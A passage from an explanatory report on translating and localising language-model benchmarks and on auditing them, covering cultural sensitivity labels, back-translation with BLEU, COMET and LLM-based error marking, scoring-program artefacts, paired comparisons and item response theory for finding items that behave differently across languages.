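In the same study, Thellmann and colleagues tested how consistently people apply the label, using 100 native items each in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. Three professional annotators, all native speakers, independently labelled each item as sensitive or agnostic. All three agreed on 91% of the Estonian items but only 65% of the Norwegian ones.

The Danish result looks contradictory. The annotators agreed unanimously on 84% of items, yet Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kappa subtracts the agreement that would be expected by chance. In Danish, 277 of the 300 ratings were "sensitive", or 92.3%. Two people who each gave that label at random 92.3% of the time would agree on

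0.923² + 0.077² ≈ 0.858

of the items. The actual rate for pairs of annotators was 0.893, so

κ = (0.893 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) ≈ 0.25

The annotators agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance because chance agreement was so high. Another measure, Gwet's AC1, uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement when one label dominates, and gives 0.88 for the same ratings.

The low kappa partly reflects real disagreement about which items are agnostic. The published counts imply that all three annotators called 82 items sensitive and two agnostic, and split on the other 16. So of the 18 items that at least one annotator called agnostic, all three agreed on only two. The Danish items come from citizenship and residence exams, where nearly every question needs local knowledge, so the sample shows very little about whether annotators can recognise the exceptions. Estonian had a better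 mix of items, and its kappa was 0.83.

Annotators found it harder to say what kind of knowledge an item needed, and all three gave different answers on 23 of the 500 items. A test-maker can therefore use the sensitive label to find items to review, but shouldn't rely on one person's view of why an item is sensitive.

The label also doesn't show what to do with an item. Questions about the Danish and US constitutions are both labelled sensitive, but the Danish one belongs in a test of what Danish citizens should know, while the US one may be a poor choice for it.

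### Adapting tasks for an agent

Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, describe a more thorough procedure. They work for LILT, a translation company, and adapted GAIA, a test of agents (models that search the web and use other tools to complete a task). They started from machine translations of 165 tasks into Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese, and checked three things besides the language:

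- *Functional alignment* means that the official answer still fits the question. One task asks for a three-letter Olympic country code, and the answer is CUB, for Cuba. The machine had translated it as the Arabic for "lion cub". Other answers do need translating, such as a chess move whose notation differs in German.
- *Cultural alignment* means that the setting makes sense locally. A task about returning bottles on an American road trip got Korean roads, metric units and a Korean recycling scheme. If there was no local equivalent, the American setting stayed.
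- *Difficulty calibration* means that the task is about as hard as before. One English riddle is written backwards. The Korean draft reversed only the clue word, which made the riddle easier to read, so the reviewers reversed the whole sentence.

Simple programs first checked for text in the wrong language, missing numbers and leaked answers. Language models then assessed fluency, accuracy, cultural fit and whether the answer matched the question. A trained bilingual linguist corrected each task, and another linguist and a machine learning researcher reviewed the result.

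The corrections raised scores by between 10.9 points (GPT-5.4 in Portuguese, from 47.3% to 58.2%) and 32.7 points (Claude Opus 4.6 in Hindi, from 29.7% to 62.4%). They included both repairs to bad translations and changes of setting. Nobody tested a version with only the translation errors fixed, so the benefit of cultural adaptation is unknown.

Kim and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result changed between right and wrong after a correction on 67.9% of tasks with a functional problem, about half of those with a cultural problem and 40.6% of those with a fluency problem. But many tasks had several problems, and as with the repaired Spanish items, some results would have changed on a second try anyway.

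The difficulty check also relied on judgement. Reviewers were supposed to work through the tasks themselves, for example by searching the web in the local language, but they didn't run agents on the tasks during the review. Since the English tasks kept their American settings, the remaining gaps between English and the other languages may reflect differences in difficulty as well as language.

### Can a language model do the adapting?

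This much human work is expensive, and language models can adapt a problem in seconds. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to adapt 60 GSM8K problems into seven languages of India, Pakistan and Italy. All three models made the same kind of change to a name, food or other detail in 62.5% of cases, but chose the same replacement in only 33.5%.

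Much of this disagreement is harmless, since an Italian girl can be called Giulia or Chiara, but some choices were wrong. The instructions specified Bengali-speaking pupils in India, but 77 of 101 currency mentions used the taka, the currency of Bangladesh. In Urdu and Sindhi, an Easter egg hunt became an egg-searching competition for Eid, although egg hunts are not an Eid custom. The models also handled units inconsistently, so an adapted exam could have pounds in one problem and kilograms in the next. Newer models may do better, but a local reader should still check their work.

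### Matching the choice to the purpose

There is a good case for keeping some foreign content, because people in Turkey ask about other countries when they trade, travel or apply to universities abroad. A model that knows only Turkish matters would serve them badly. Kim and colleagues accept that literal translations suit expatriates, but think localised tasks better represent most users. They add that an agent given an American task in Korean may translate it back into English and solve the original.

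The argument against translating questions unchanged is that this rewards familiarity with the United States. Singh and colleagues warn that developers who optimise for translated exams may make American knowledge the standard for every language. This objection applies more to MMLU's mix of countries than to foreign content in general. When Turkish users ask about other countries, they will often ask about Germany or Azerbaijan, which MMLU barely covers. A test of knowledge about the wider world should cover the countries that its users ask about.

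The choice for an individual item depends partly on whether the foreign content is part of what the item tests, as it is in a question about US income tax. In the apple problem, the foreign shop is only background, and any other shop would do.

If the aim is to compare one model's performance in English and Turkish, the apple problem can use either dollars and pounds or lira and kilograms, as long as both versions use the same units. The American tax question can stay too, as long as both versions name the country.

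If the aim is to find out whether a model can help Turkish users with everyday arithmetic, the apple problem should have realistic Turkish prices, not just a different currency symbol. The test-maker should first try the new numbers on models in English to see whether they make the problem easier or harder.

If the exam is meant to test what people in Turkey need to know, a Turkish tax question should replace the American one, because changing only the names and currency would still leave a question about an American rule.

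A developer who wants to measure general knowledge might instead drop every sensitive item. That removes much of the American content but also changes the mix of subjects. In the Global MMLU sample, the share of humanities questions would fall from 22.8% to 10.1%, while science and mathematics would rise from 33.3% to 45.0%. Singh and colleagues recommend keeping both the sensitive and the non-sensitive items and reporting a separate score for each, so readers can use the one that suits their purpose.

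## How well do back-translation and native-speaker review find faulty items?

Test-makers can look for faulty items before any model answers them, usually by translating the text back into English, having native speakers read it, and running programs that check the files or rate the translation. All of these methods miss some faults, and in most large exams people have read only a small part of the translated text.

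### The return trip

A language model can do the back-translation for an AI benchmark, so the method is cheap even with 14,000 items. It works well when the translator has replaced one idea with another. One MMLU biology item asks about a species that has one young at a time and a long lifespan for its size. Yukhymenko and colleagues found an existing Ukrainian translation that turned "lifespan" into "life cycle", which refers to stages of development, not length of life. A back-translator will probably write "life cycle", and anyone who compares the two English texts can then see the mistake.

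Back-translation hides other errors. In the French item where a moral "wrong" became "Faux", the French word means factually false. But "wrong" is also a correct English translation of "faux", so the back-translation can match the original exactly while the French item asks something else. In a milder case, an option in the Ukrainian biology item calls the organism "watery", which a sensible back-translator would correct to "aquatic".

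Back-translation also flags sound items, because translating back into the original language adds errors. A mismatch shows only that one of the two translations is wrong, and someone who reads the target language has to find out which. This makes the method much less appealing to test-makers who don't read that language.

### Two history items that were different questions

Lin and colleagues had DeepSeek's model translate 228 Chinese MMMLU items, four from each subject, back into English. They compared the results with the English originals using BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, and set aside every item that scored below 0.30.

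BLEU takes the single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in the new text and works out what share of each also occurs in the original. It then averages the four shares by multiplying them and taking the fourth root, with a penalty if the new text is too short. Suppose the original sentence is "It has a relatively long lifespan for its body size", and the back-translation has "life cycle" instead of "lifespan":

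BLEU = (9/11 × 7/10 × 5/9 × 3/8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.59

This mistake passes the filter easily, with a score slightly above the Chinese items' average of 0.57. By contrast, the faithful back-translation "This animal lives for a long time relative to its size" scores zero because it shares no pair of neighbouring words with the original.

The two world history items that were different questions from their English counterparts had BLEU scores of 0.041 and 0.025. Unrelated questions share hardly any phrases, so BLEU is good at catching this kind of fault. But 13 of the other 226 items also scored below 0.30. These were presumably the right questions, and some may have been good translations whose back-translations used different words from the original English.

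BLEU can't measure difficulty because it compares only the English original and the English back-translation. A common Ukrainian word and a rare technical one may come back as the same English word and get the same score, although the rare one makes the item harder. BLEU also weights all words equally, so losing "not" lowers the score no more than losing "the".

Lin and colleagues identified the two history items with an even simpler check, comparing the letters of the official answers in the Chinese and English files. This takes very little effort, but it would miss about one in four swapped four-option items because their letters would match by chance. The sample had only four world history items, so two mismatches suggest that the fault may affect more of the subject. The fault may also be in Global MMLU, which takes its Chinese text from MMMLU.

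### How much of Global MMLU did people check?

Singh and colleagues ran all of MMLU through Google Translate for 41 languages. They avoided translating with language models partly because models tend to favour their own text. For ten of the languages, they then used MMMLU's professional translations. Paid professionals edited Google's version in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, volunteers edited it in 11 other languages, and nobody edited it in the remaining 16.

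The label "volunteer-translated" promises less than it seems to. A language qualified once people had translated 50 items, which is 0.4% of the exam.

The professionals and volunteers together made 7,565 edits, which Singh and colleagues report as 36.9% of the items reviewed. That implies they reviewed about 20,500 items, a tenth of all the items in those 15 languages. The per-language averages imply a larger share, about 15%, and Yukhymenko and colleagues put the corrected share at about 20%. By any of these figures, most of the text is still Google's translation. If the reviewed items were typical, more than a third of the rest would also need a change, though perhaps only a small one.

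The professionals edited 38.5% of items and the volunteers 17.7%. Singh and colleagues warn that this difference probably reflects how much time people had rather than how good the translations were. The languages support this explanation, since the volunteers reviewed Amharic and Sinhala, where Google Translate is unlikely to be better than in the professionals' French and Spanish. A volunteer leaving an item unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the item was correct.

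### Three editors for every item

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BenchMAX*, had people edit nearly everything. Their suite tests models in 17 languages on tasks that include arithmetic, programming and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The procedure had four steps:

1. Google Translate or GPT-4o drafted a translation.
2. Three native speakers who were also proficient in English each edited the draft. Those who edited science questions needed at least a bachelor's degree.
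3. Programs checked the edits. Some tested formal rules, such as whether a required keyword was still there. The model Qwen2.5-72B also rated the translation and explained its faults. Items that failed went back to the editors, and each dataset went through at least three rounds.
4. GPT-4o-mini chose one of the three edited versions by comparing them in pairs, in both orders.

Originally, a fourth human annotator was supposed to choose among the three versions, but this annotator tended to pick whichever came first. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the versions being equally good. They may be right, though someone who had stopped reading carefully would do the same. All three editors also started from the same machine draft, so any error in it that they all missed is in every version, and choosing between the versions can't remove it.

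Scores on the science questions, the part most like an exam, were modestly higher on the edited text. Averaged over the languages, Qwen2.5-72B scored 39.4% on it, 37.8% on GPT-4o-mini's unedited translation and 36.9% on Google's. The differences were much larger on instruction-following tests. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Google mishandling the formal requirements and GPT-4o-mini sometimes carrying out an instruction instead of translating it. They take the higher scores as a sign of more accurate measurement. That interpretation is more convincing for the instruction-following tests, where translation had broken some instructions, than for the science questions.

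### What native speakers found in Icelandic tests

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined existing Icelandic tests. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled sample items from 12 tests as valid, flawed (for example in grammar or vocabulary) or severely flawed. The last label covered wrong answers and very poor machine translation.

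The table shows results for five translated tests. Two are versions of the science test ARC, one used by the Icelandic company Miðeind and the other by EuroEval, a European ranking of models. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Icelandic test | Translation | Items labelled | Result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
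| HellaSwag | Machine | 250 | None valid | 0.22 |
| MMLU | Machine | 28 | Under 10% valid | 0.31 |
| ARC (EuroEval) | Machine | 112 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed | 0.39 |
| ARC (Miðeind) | Machine, with local names | 112 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed | 0.61 |
| Winogrande | Human, localised | 109 | None severely flawed | 0.54 |

All three annotators rejected every HellaSwag item, so their low agreement reflects only differences over how bad the items were. The MMLU result is much less certain because it is based on 28 items.

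Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both versions of ARC, so readers can infer little about a translation's quality from which model produced it. Both versions have striking faults. Miðeind's version changes Louis Pasteur's name to Louis Guðmundsson in a question about his process for treating milk. One item in EuroEval's version is just the Icelandic word for "gases" written 399 times.

Tests described as human-translated can also contain faulty items. According to the Belebele paper, fluent experts translated this reading test without machine help. But in one Icelandic item whose options are countries and other political entities, the official answer is "kalkúnn", the bird, instead of the country Turkey. Ingimundarson and colleagues reasonably conclude that the translators used some machine translation.

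They also found that fluency ratings are a poor substitute for a full check. In MultiWikiQA, a language model wrote questions about Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers had rated the fluency of its Icelandic at about 2.7 out of 3, yet fewer than half of the sampled items were valid. One invalid item asks for the parents of a man the article never mentions.

The study's annotators knew which tests came from machines, and this may have made them stricter. The study also did not measure the effect on scores, which may be much smaller than the share of invalid items suggests.

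### What reviewers need to know and see

A native speaker who doesn't know the subject can miss a wrong technical term. One ARC item asks which protist has two whip-like tails and makes its own food. Miðeind's Icelandic version calls it "tvíflagella", which isn't an Icelandic word; the correct term is "tvísvipa". A reviewer who hasn't studied biology could easily take the invented word for an unfamiliar technical term. Similarly, a German speaker without legal training may not notice that a translator has confused two kinds of provisional contract.

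MMLU has 57 subjects, so no single reviewer is qualified for all of it. Huang and colleagues required reviewers to have a degree, but they don't say that it had to match the subject, and a degree in another field helps less.

Reviewers can also miss faults when they use the English text to work out what an unclear translation means. Singh and colleagues showed their editors the English item beside the translation. An editor who has just read "wrong" knows that the question is about morals, and may accept "Faux" without noticing how a French reader would understand it.

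Reviewers who never saw the English could miss other faults. They could approve both mismatched history items, which may read well in Chinese, or a fluent item whose numbers or units have changed. It would be sensible for one reviewer to answer the item from the translation alone and for another to compare it with the English afterwards. Nobody in these projects measured how many more faults this would find.

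Careful reviewers sometimes disagree about which items are faulty. One of the paper's authors and an independent checker separately reviewed 50 of Lin and colleagues' Chinese rewrites. The author accepted 49 and the checker accepted 46. One of the checker's extra objections was that a rewrite confused "half-sister" with "step-sister", which would matter in a question about inheritance. The two agreed on 94% of the items, but kappa was only 0.38 because one verdict dominated, as with the Danish cultural labels.

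### How the AI safety institutes checked their translations

In the first joint testing exercise by national AI safety institutes, the US institute ran Llama 3.1 405B on MMMLU in 14 languages. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes no separate check of the translations. It concludes that working with native speakers could make such tests more balanced, for instance by supplying worked examples in each language instead of only in English.

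For a later exercise, institutes and government bodies from several countries translated 699 English prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests. They translated them into nine languages, though not the full set into every language. People translated some of the text and machines the rest, and native speakers validated the translations. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the quality was still uneven. Some translated prompts kept English names, and others mentioned Japanese media figures who may mean little to people elsewhere.

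Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation isn't enough and that, ideally, people would rewrite each prompt for the local culture, though even then the versions would be hard to make equivalent. Their reviewers validated the language of the prompts, which doesn't establish that a prompt is as provocative in Telugu as in English.

The institutes also had people check a model's automatic scoring of the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the results at first looked fairly similar across languages, but expert reviewers then found discrepancies. Scoring can be faulty even when the translated prompts are good.

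### Programs that check structure and quality

Some faults need no knowledge of the language. In their audit of the EU20 suite, Thellmann and colleagues wrote programs to check that:

- the official answer was in the same position as in English
- no question or option was empty
- each item was in the same part of the test as in English
- each item existed in all 20 languages

The audit found every official answer in the right position. Besides the empty options and mixed-up examples described earlier, it found that the German HellaSwag lacked 63 items that other languages had. HellaSwag's solved examples also came from the test itself, so a model could occasionally see a question together with its answer. Thellmann and colleagues calculated that this could raise a score by at most 0.08 points. They had DeepL translate the missing and broken parts again.

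Such checks are easy to run and reliable, but an item can pass them with almost any text in it. The Icelandic item that repeats "gases" 399 times passes because it isn't empty.

The audit checked meaning with xCOMET-XXL, one of the COMET neural networks, which are trained to predict how people would rate a translation, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Median scores were 0.97 to 0.98 for ARC, 0.83 to 0.94 for MMLU and only 0.42 to 0.65 for HellaSwag. Scores varied more between tests than between languages. HellaSwag's low scores fit the Icelandic finding, although a different system produced the Icelandic translation.

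Longer translations scored lower in almost every case, and HellaSwag has the longest texts. A long text gives a translator more chances to make mistakes, but COMET may also rate long texts lower whatever their quality. Huang and colleagues found that COMET gave German translations by the model Gemma 2 27B a score of 96 out of 100 for arithmetic problems, 78 for science and 47 for programming tasks, which contain a lot of code that should stay unchanged. They judged COMET unreliable for specialised text, and much of MMLU is specialised.

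COMET is probably less suited to deciding which service translates best. Thellmann and colleagues compared three translations of 2,378 MMLU items into German, Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian. One was by DeepL, one was by ChatGPT (from the Okapi collection) and one came from Global MMLU. DeepL had the highest median COMET score in all five languages. The French medians were 0.91 for DeepL, 0.89 for ChatGPT and 0.88 for Global MMLU.

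People had translated or edited at least part of Global MMLU's text, but none of DeepL's. DeepL's translations may have been better, but Thellmann and colleagues suggest that DeepL's phrasing simply suits COMET. If so, an editor who makes a sentence more natural could lower the sentence's COMET score.

### Can a language model mark the errors?

A single quality score doesn't show where the error is. Thellmann and colleagues tested whether language models could mark the faulty words. Professional translators and linguists marked the errors in 225 segments of EU20, 25 in each of nine languages. The researchers compared these markings with those of four language models and xCOMET-XXL. A model's marking counted as a match if its overlap with the professional's covered at least 80% of the shorter marking.

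The summary score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's markings that match a professional's, and recall is the share of the professional's markings that the model also made.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.2 did best, with a mean F1 of 0.55 and a mean recall of 0.44. Together these imply a precision of about 0.73. If a professional marked 100 errors, GPT-5.2 would mark about 60 passages. Of these, 44 would match and 16 wouldn't, and it would miss the other 56 errors:

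F1 = 2 × 44 / (100 + 60) = 0.55

A model this good can help decide which items people should read first. Marking one error is enough to send an item for review, so the model probably catches more than 44% of the faulty items. But an item it leaves unmarked can't be assumed correct. Performance varied between languages, from an F1 of 0.34 to 0.78, so a good result in one language doesn't mean the model will do well in another.

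It is unclear how far 0.55 is below what a person would achieve, because only one professional worked on each language and another might have marked different passages. Some of GPT-5.2's 16 unmatched markings could be real errors that the professional missed.

The other markers did much worse, with a mean F1 of 0.28 for xCOMET-XXL, 0.23 for Mistral-Large, 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for LLaMA-4. This weakens one part of the EU20 audit, which used the last three models to map errors across the whole suite. The audit classed an item as clean if most of the three found no errors, and 66% of MMLU items and 73% of ARC items met that test. But each model found fewer than a fifth of the errors that the professionals found, so many of those items probably contain errors.

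Checking whole items can also miss faults. GPT-4o passed all 119 of Lin and colleagues' Chinese rewrites, but a human checker then found that one had lost the numbered statements the question was about, making it unanswerable.

### A pipeline that picks its own best translation

*Recovered in Translation*, the paper by Yukhymenko and colleagues, tries to make better translations instead of looking for errors afterwards. Its pipeline offers two main methods, both of which keep a question and its options together:

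- *Universal Self-Improvement* has a model write several translations, usually five, and then combine their best parts into one.
- *T-RANK* also starts with several translations. The model ranks them in repeated rounds, with each translation appearing once in every position, and then corrects the winner. With five translations this takes 11 requests per item.

The translations rotate through the list so that each takes a turn in the positions that models favour. When GPT-4o-mini ranked five Ukrainian translations of each MMLU item, the one listed second got an average rank of 2.1, better than the 3 expected from an unbiased judge. According to Yukhymenko and colleagues, rotation also helps the model detect more errors. A judge that sees only one order tends to check the other translations for the first one's faults and miss new ones.

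Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the new MMLU translations with Global MMLU's. It rated the new version better for 62% of the Ukrainian items and Global MMLU's better for 14%, and rated the rest as ties. The figures were 60% and 19% for Romanian, and 53% and 25% for Lithuanian. The new translations are probably better on average, but Global MMLU is a weak baseline. Its Lithuanian version is Google's unedited translation, and volunteers edited only part of the Ukrainian and Romanian versions.

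The judge was another language model, which could miss the same errors as the model that translated the exam. Some models also scored lower on the new Bulgarian versions than on versions made with professional help, which is another reason for doubt.

Asking the model to check its own translation didn't help in a test on ordinary English–Ukrainian texts, where the average COMET score was 0.827 without the check and 0.821 with it. Yukhymenko and colleagues warn that a model told to look for errors may invent some. Writing five translations and combining them raised the score to 0.843.

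### How much has anyone read?

The table compares the checks used on several large translated tests, including MuBench, a collection in 61 languages that Yukhymenko and colleagues describe. "Agreement" means a published figure for how often reviewers agreed about translation quality.

| Test | Translation method | Share people reviewed | Reviewers | Agreement reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | Professional translators | People translated all of it | Professional translators | No |
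| Global MMLU, 15 edited languages | Google Translate, then editing | About 10–15% | Professionals in 4 languages, volunteers in 11 | Only for the cultural labels |
| Global MMLU, 16 other languages | Google Translate | None | – | – |
| BenchMAX | Google Translate or GPT-4o, then editing | All except the long documents | Three native speakers per item; a degree for science | No |
| MuBench | Automatic | Under 1% (30,000 of 3.9 million items) | Experts in 15 languages | None mentioned by Yukhymenko and colleagues |
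| Okapi | ChatGPT | None documented | – | – |
| EU20 | DeepL | 225 segments, after release | One professional in each of nine languages | No, with one reviewer per language |

The last column matters because two reviewers who work separately can show roughly how many faults both of them missed. Suppose Ayşe and Deniz check the same 500 Turkish items. Ayşe finds 30 faulty ones, Deniz finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Deniz therefore found 18 of Ayşe's 30, or 60%. If Deniz also found 60% of all the faulty items, there are

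24 / 0.60 = 40

in total. Together they found 36, so about four are left. The real number is probably higher, because both will have noticed the most obvious faults and both may have missed the same subtle ones. A test-maker could get such an estimate from a few hundred items, without having anyone read the whole exam.

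## What can be learned by giving models the same questions in several languages?

Reviewers judge an item by its text, and models' answers provide a second kind of evidence. If dozens of models solve an item in English but fail it in Turkish, the item is worth rechecking, even if every reviewer approved it.

In parallel evaluation, a benchmark maker gives every version of an exam to the same model, whereas PISA has to compare different children. A bilingual 15-year-old would remember the questions the second time, but a model keeps no memory of the other versions if each question starts a new session. The model may still read one language better than another, but that difference is often what researchers want to find out.

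### What two averages hide

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and Turkish and scores 80% and 70%. The individual answers might look like this:

| | Right in Turkish | Wrong in Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 66 | 14 |
| Wrong in English | 4 | 16 |

The model lost 14 questions in Turkish and gained four, which gives the gap of ten points. Ten losses and no gains would produce the same averages of 80% and 70%, and so would 30 losses and 20 gains. In that last case half of the answers change with the language, which a reader couldn't tell from the averages alone.

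Using the same questions also makes the gap more certain. If the model had answered 100 questions in English and a different 100 in Turkish, the standard error of the gap would be

√(80 × 20 / 100 + 70 × 30 / 100) ≈ 6.1 points

With matched questions, only the ones that changed add uncertainty:

√(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)² / 100) ≈ 4.1 points

Using matched questions narrows the 95% confidence interval for the model's drop in Turkish from between −2 and 22 points to between 2 and 18. Only the narrower interval excludes zero, so only the matched questions give reasonable evidence that the model does worse in Turkish.

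The Chinese audit by Lin and colleagues has a real example, though both versions are in English. GPT-4o-mini answered 209 MMLU items in the original wording and again after they had been translated into Chinese and back. Its scores were nearly equal, at 74.6% and 74.2%, but it got 11 items right only in the original and ten only in the back-translation. Some of those 21 results would probably have changed on a second try even with the same wording, but reviewers could read 21 items closely instead of 209.

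### How the set-up can create a gap

The reliability of a matched comparison depends on its procedure. Hong and colleagues, who built the test from Korean licensing exams, also made KMMLU-Redux, which has 2,587 questions from Korean technical qualification exams. The questions are always in Korean, but they tested some models with instructions in English and in Korean. The table shows five of these models' scores on both tests.

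| Model | KMMLU-Redux, English instructions | KMMLU-Redux, Korean instructions | KMMLU-Pro, English instructions | KMMLU-Pro, Korean instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 67.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 | 28.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.6 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.5 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 70.6 |
| o4-mini | 75.8 | 76.2 | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 | 69.1 | 61.1 | 60.7 |

Llama 4 Scout's knowledge of Korean engineering can't have changed between the two runs. Each model was instructed to finish with "Answer:", or its Korean equivalent, and a letter. The two Llama models ended with "The best answer is" instead, even when the instructions were in Korean. The scoring program for the Korean runs searched for the Korean word for "answer", which that English phrase doesn't contain. Much of the 22-point drop therefore probably comes from answers the program missed rather than wrong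 ones, although Hong and colleagues didn't count how many.

Their comparison also covers only models that did better overall with English instructions, so it can't show how many do better with Korean ones. Other results are mixed. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025), three models did slightly worse on average when the standing instructions were in English than when they matched the language of the question. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) found that English instructions worked better for two models on a test about emotional responses in different cultures. No single instruction language is fair to every model, so it is safer to try both English and the language of the question.

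**Reading the answer.** The official answers in MGSM use the same digits in every language, but the models' answers don't. The scoring program that Peter and colleagues first used deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point. A French answer of "2.000", meaning two thousand, therefore counted as 2. The program also couldn't handle Bengali numerals. Besides correcting the items, as described earlier, Peter and colleagues wrote a better program and measured the two repairs separately:

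| Model and language | Neither repair | New program only | Corrected items only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek V3, French | 91.2 | 91.2 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bengali | 90.4 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 98.8 |

Without either repair, DeepSeek V3 appears to be 11 points better than GPT-5 at French arithmetic. The new program alone cuts that lead to about one point. For Gemma in Bengali, the numerals caused almost the whole problem. Testing one repair at a time can be misleading, because each repair alone adds only 1.2 points to Gemini's Bengali score, while the two together add 8.4.

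A formatting error nearly led Lin and colleagues to publish a false finding. In their experiment with more natural Chinese, the rewritten options already began with "A.", "B." and so on, and their program added the labels again. Options therefore appeared as "A. A. text", but only in the rewritten version. At first the rewriting seemed to affect models from Chinese developers differently from OpenAI's models. Once the researchers removed the duplicate labels and excluded GLM-4.5, the difference between the two groups was −0.1 points, with an interval from −5.3 to 5.8.

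GLM-4.5 also contributed to the problem. Without the doubled labels, it gave a readable answer to only 34% of the rewritten items, so the duplication had apparently helped it answer in the right format. Reading a few complete prompts from each version, as the models receive them, would expose this kind of fault in minutes.

**Output limits.** In the same audit, GPT-5.4-mini gave a readable answer to 86.4% of the English items and 82.5% of the Chinese ones. The rest were empty, probably because the model used up its permitted output before it reached an answer. Suppose it would solve 88% of the items it answers in either language. If empty answers count as wrong, its scores are

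English: 0.864 × 88 ≈ 76.0%

Chinese: 0.825 × 88 ≈ 72.6%

That is a gap of more than three points with no difference in knowledge. Leaving out the empty answers also biases the score, since a model tends to reach the length limit on the questions it finds hard. The same limit can be tighter in one language than another, because models usually need more tokens (the pieces into which they split text) to write a sentence in Telugu than in English.

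### Item response theory from the beginning

A percentage depends on the items as well as on the model. A model that scores 70% on an easy exam may be weaker than one that scores 60% on a hard exam. Item response theory, which test-makers have long used for human exams, separates the two. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, on the same scale. In the simplest version, the one-parameter model, only the difference between them matters:

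P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit (a logit) higher, and 27% if it is one logit lower. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a grid of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item. Items that few models solve get a high difficulty, b.

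Two more properties of an item can be added. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Its guessing parameter, c, is the chance that even a very weak model gets it right, which would be about 0.25 if the model guesses blindly among four options. The three-parameter model includes both:

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

If guessing is impossible, raising an item's discrimination, a, from 1 to 2 raises the chance of a correct answer from 73% to 88% for a model one logit above the item's difficulty, and lowers it from 27% to 12% for a model one logit below.

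### An item that is harder in Swahili

Item response theory gives a direct way to look for DIF. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 in English and 2.0 in Swahili. The other Swahili items are typically 0.8 logits harder than their English versions. That leaves

2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2 logits

that belong to this item alone. For a model that would otherwise have a 50% chance, those 1.2 logits lower it to

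1 / (1 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.23

or 23%. A model with an ability of 0 would have a 50% chance in English. The language-wide shift alone would lower that to 31%, and both together lower it to 12%.

The researchers get the 0.8 from anchor items, which they assume have no differential item functioning (DIF). As in exams for people, any effect that is the same on every item is removed along with the 0.8.

### A hundred models in up to 11 languages

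Dhar and colleagues did what they believe is the first systematic study of item response theory across translated tests of language models. They gave MGSM to 102 models in all 11 of its languages, and 400 Global MMLU items to 103 models in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Swahili. The two tests together produced 568,900 right or wrong answers. They fitted one-, two- and three-parameter item response models separately in each language, and for Global MMLU also in each of six subject areas.

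If translation left the items unchanged, their ranking on each parameter would be the same in every language. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings in two languages, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (one-parameter model) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination | 0.10 | 0.10 |

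Difficulty is the most stable of the three, but 0.5 is not close agreement. On MGSM, which has 250 items, the standard deviation of an item's difficulty rank across languages averaged 48.5 places. Shuffling the items at random would give about 72. Related languages agreed better, with a correlation of 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

An item's discrimination, or how well it separates strong from weak models, hardly carries over between languages. When Dhar and colleagues split the models into two halves and estimated discrimination from each half in the same MGSM language, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61, so poor estimates aren't the main reason. An item that separates models well in English may not do so in Japanese.

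Dhar and colleagues chose the most informative half of the items in one language and checked whether those items ranked new models in the same order as the full test in another language. On Global MMLU, the median rank correlation was 0.88 with the one-parameter item response model and 0.73 with the three-parameter model. On MGSM, all three versions reached about 0.95. But choosing items by the share of models that solved them worked just as well, so test-makers don't need item response theory just to shorten a test.

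For the DIF analysis they used only the one-parameter model and compared each language with English. The quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages served as anchors. On MGSM, that left 187 items to test. An average of 48.3% of them had significant DIF, from 34% in the least affected language to 63% in Swahili and Telugu. On Global MMLU the average was 31.8%:

| Language | Items with significant DIF | Average shift in logits |
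|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

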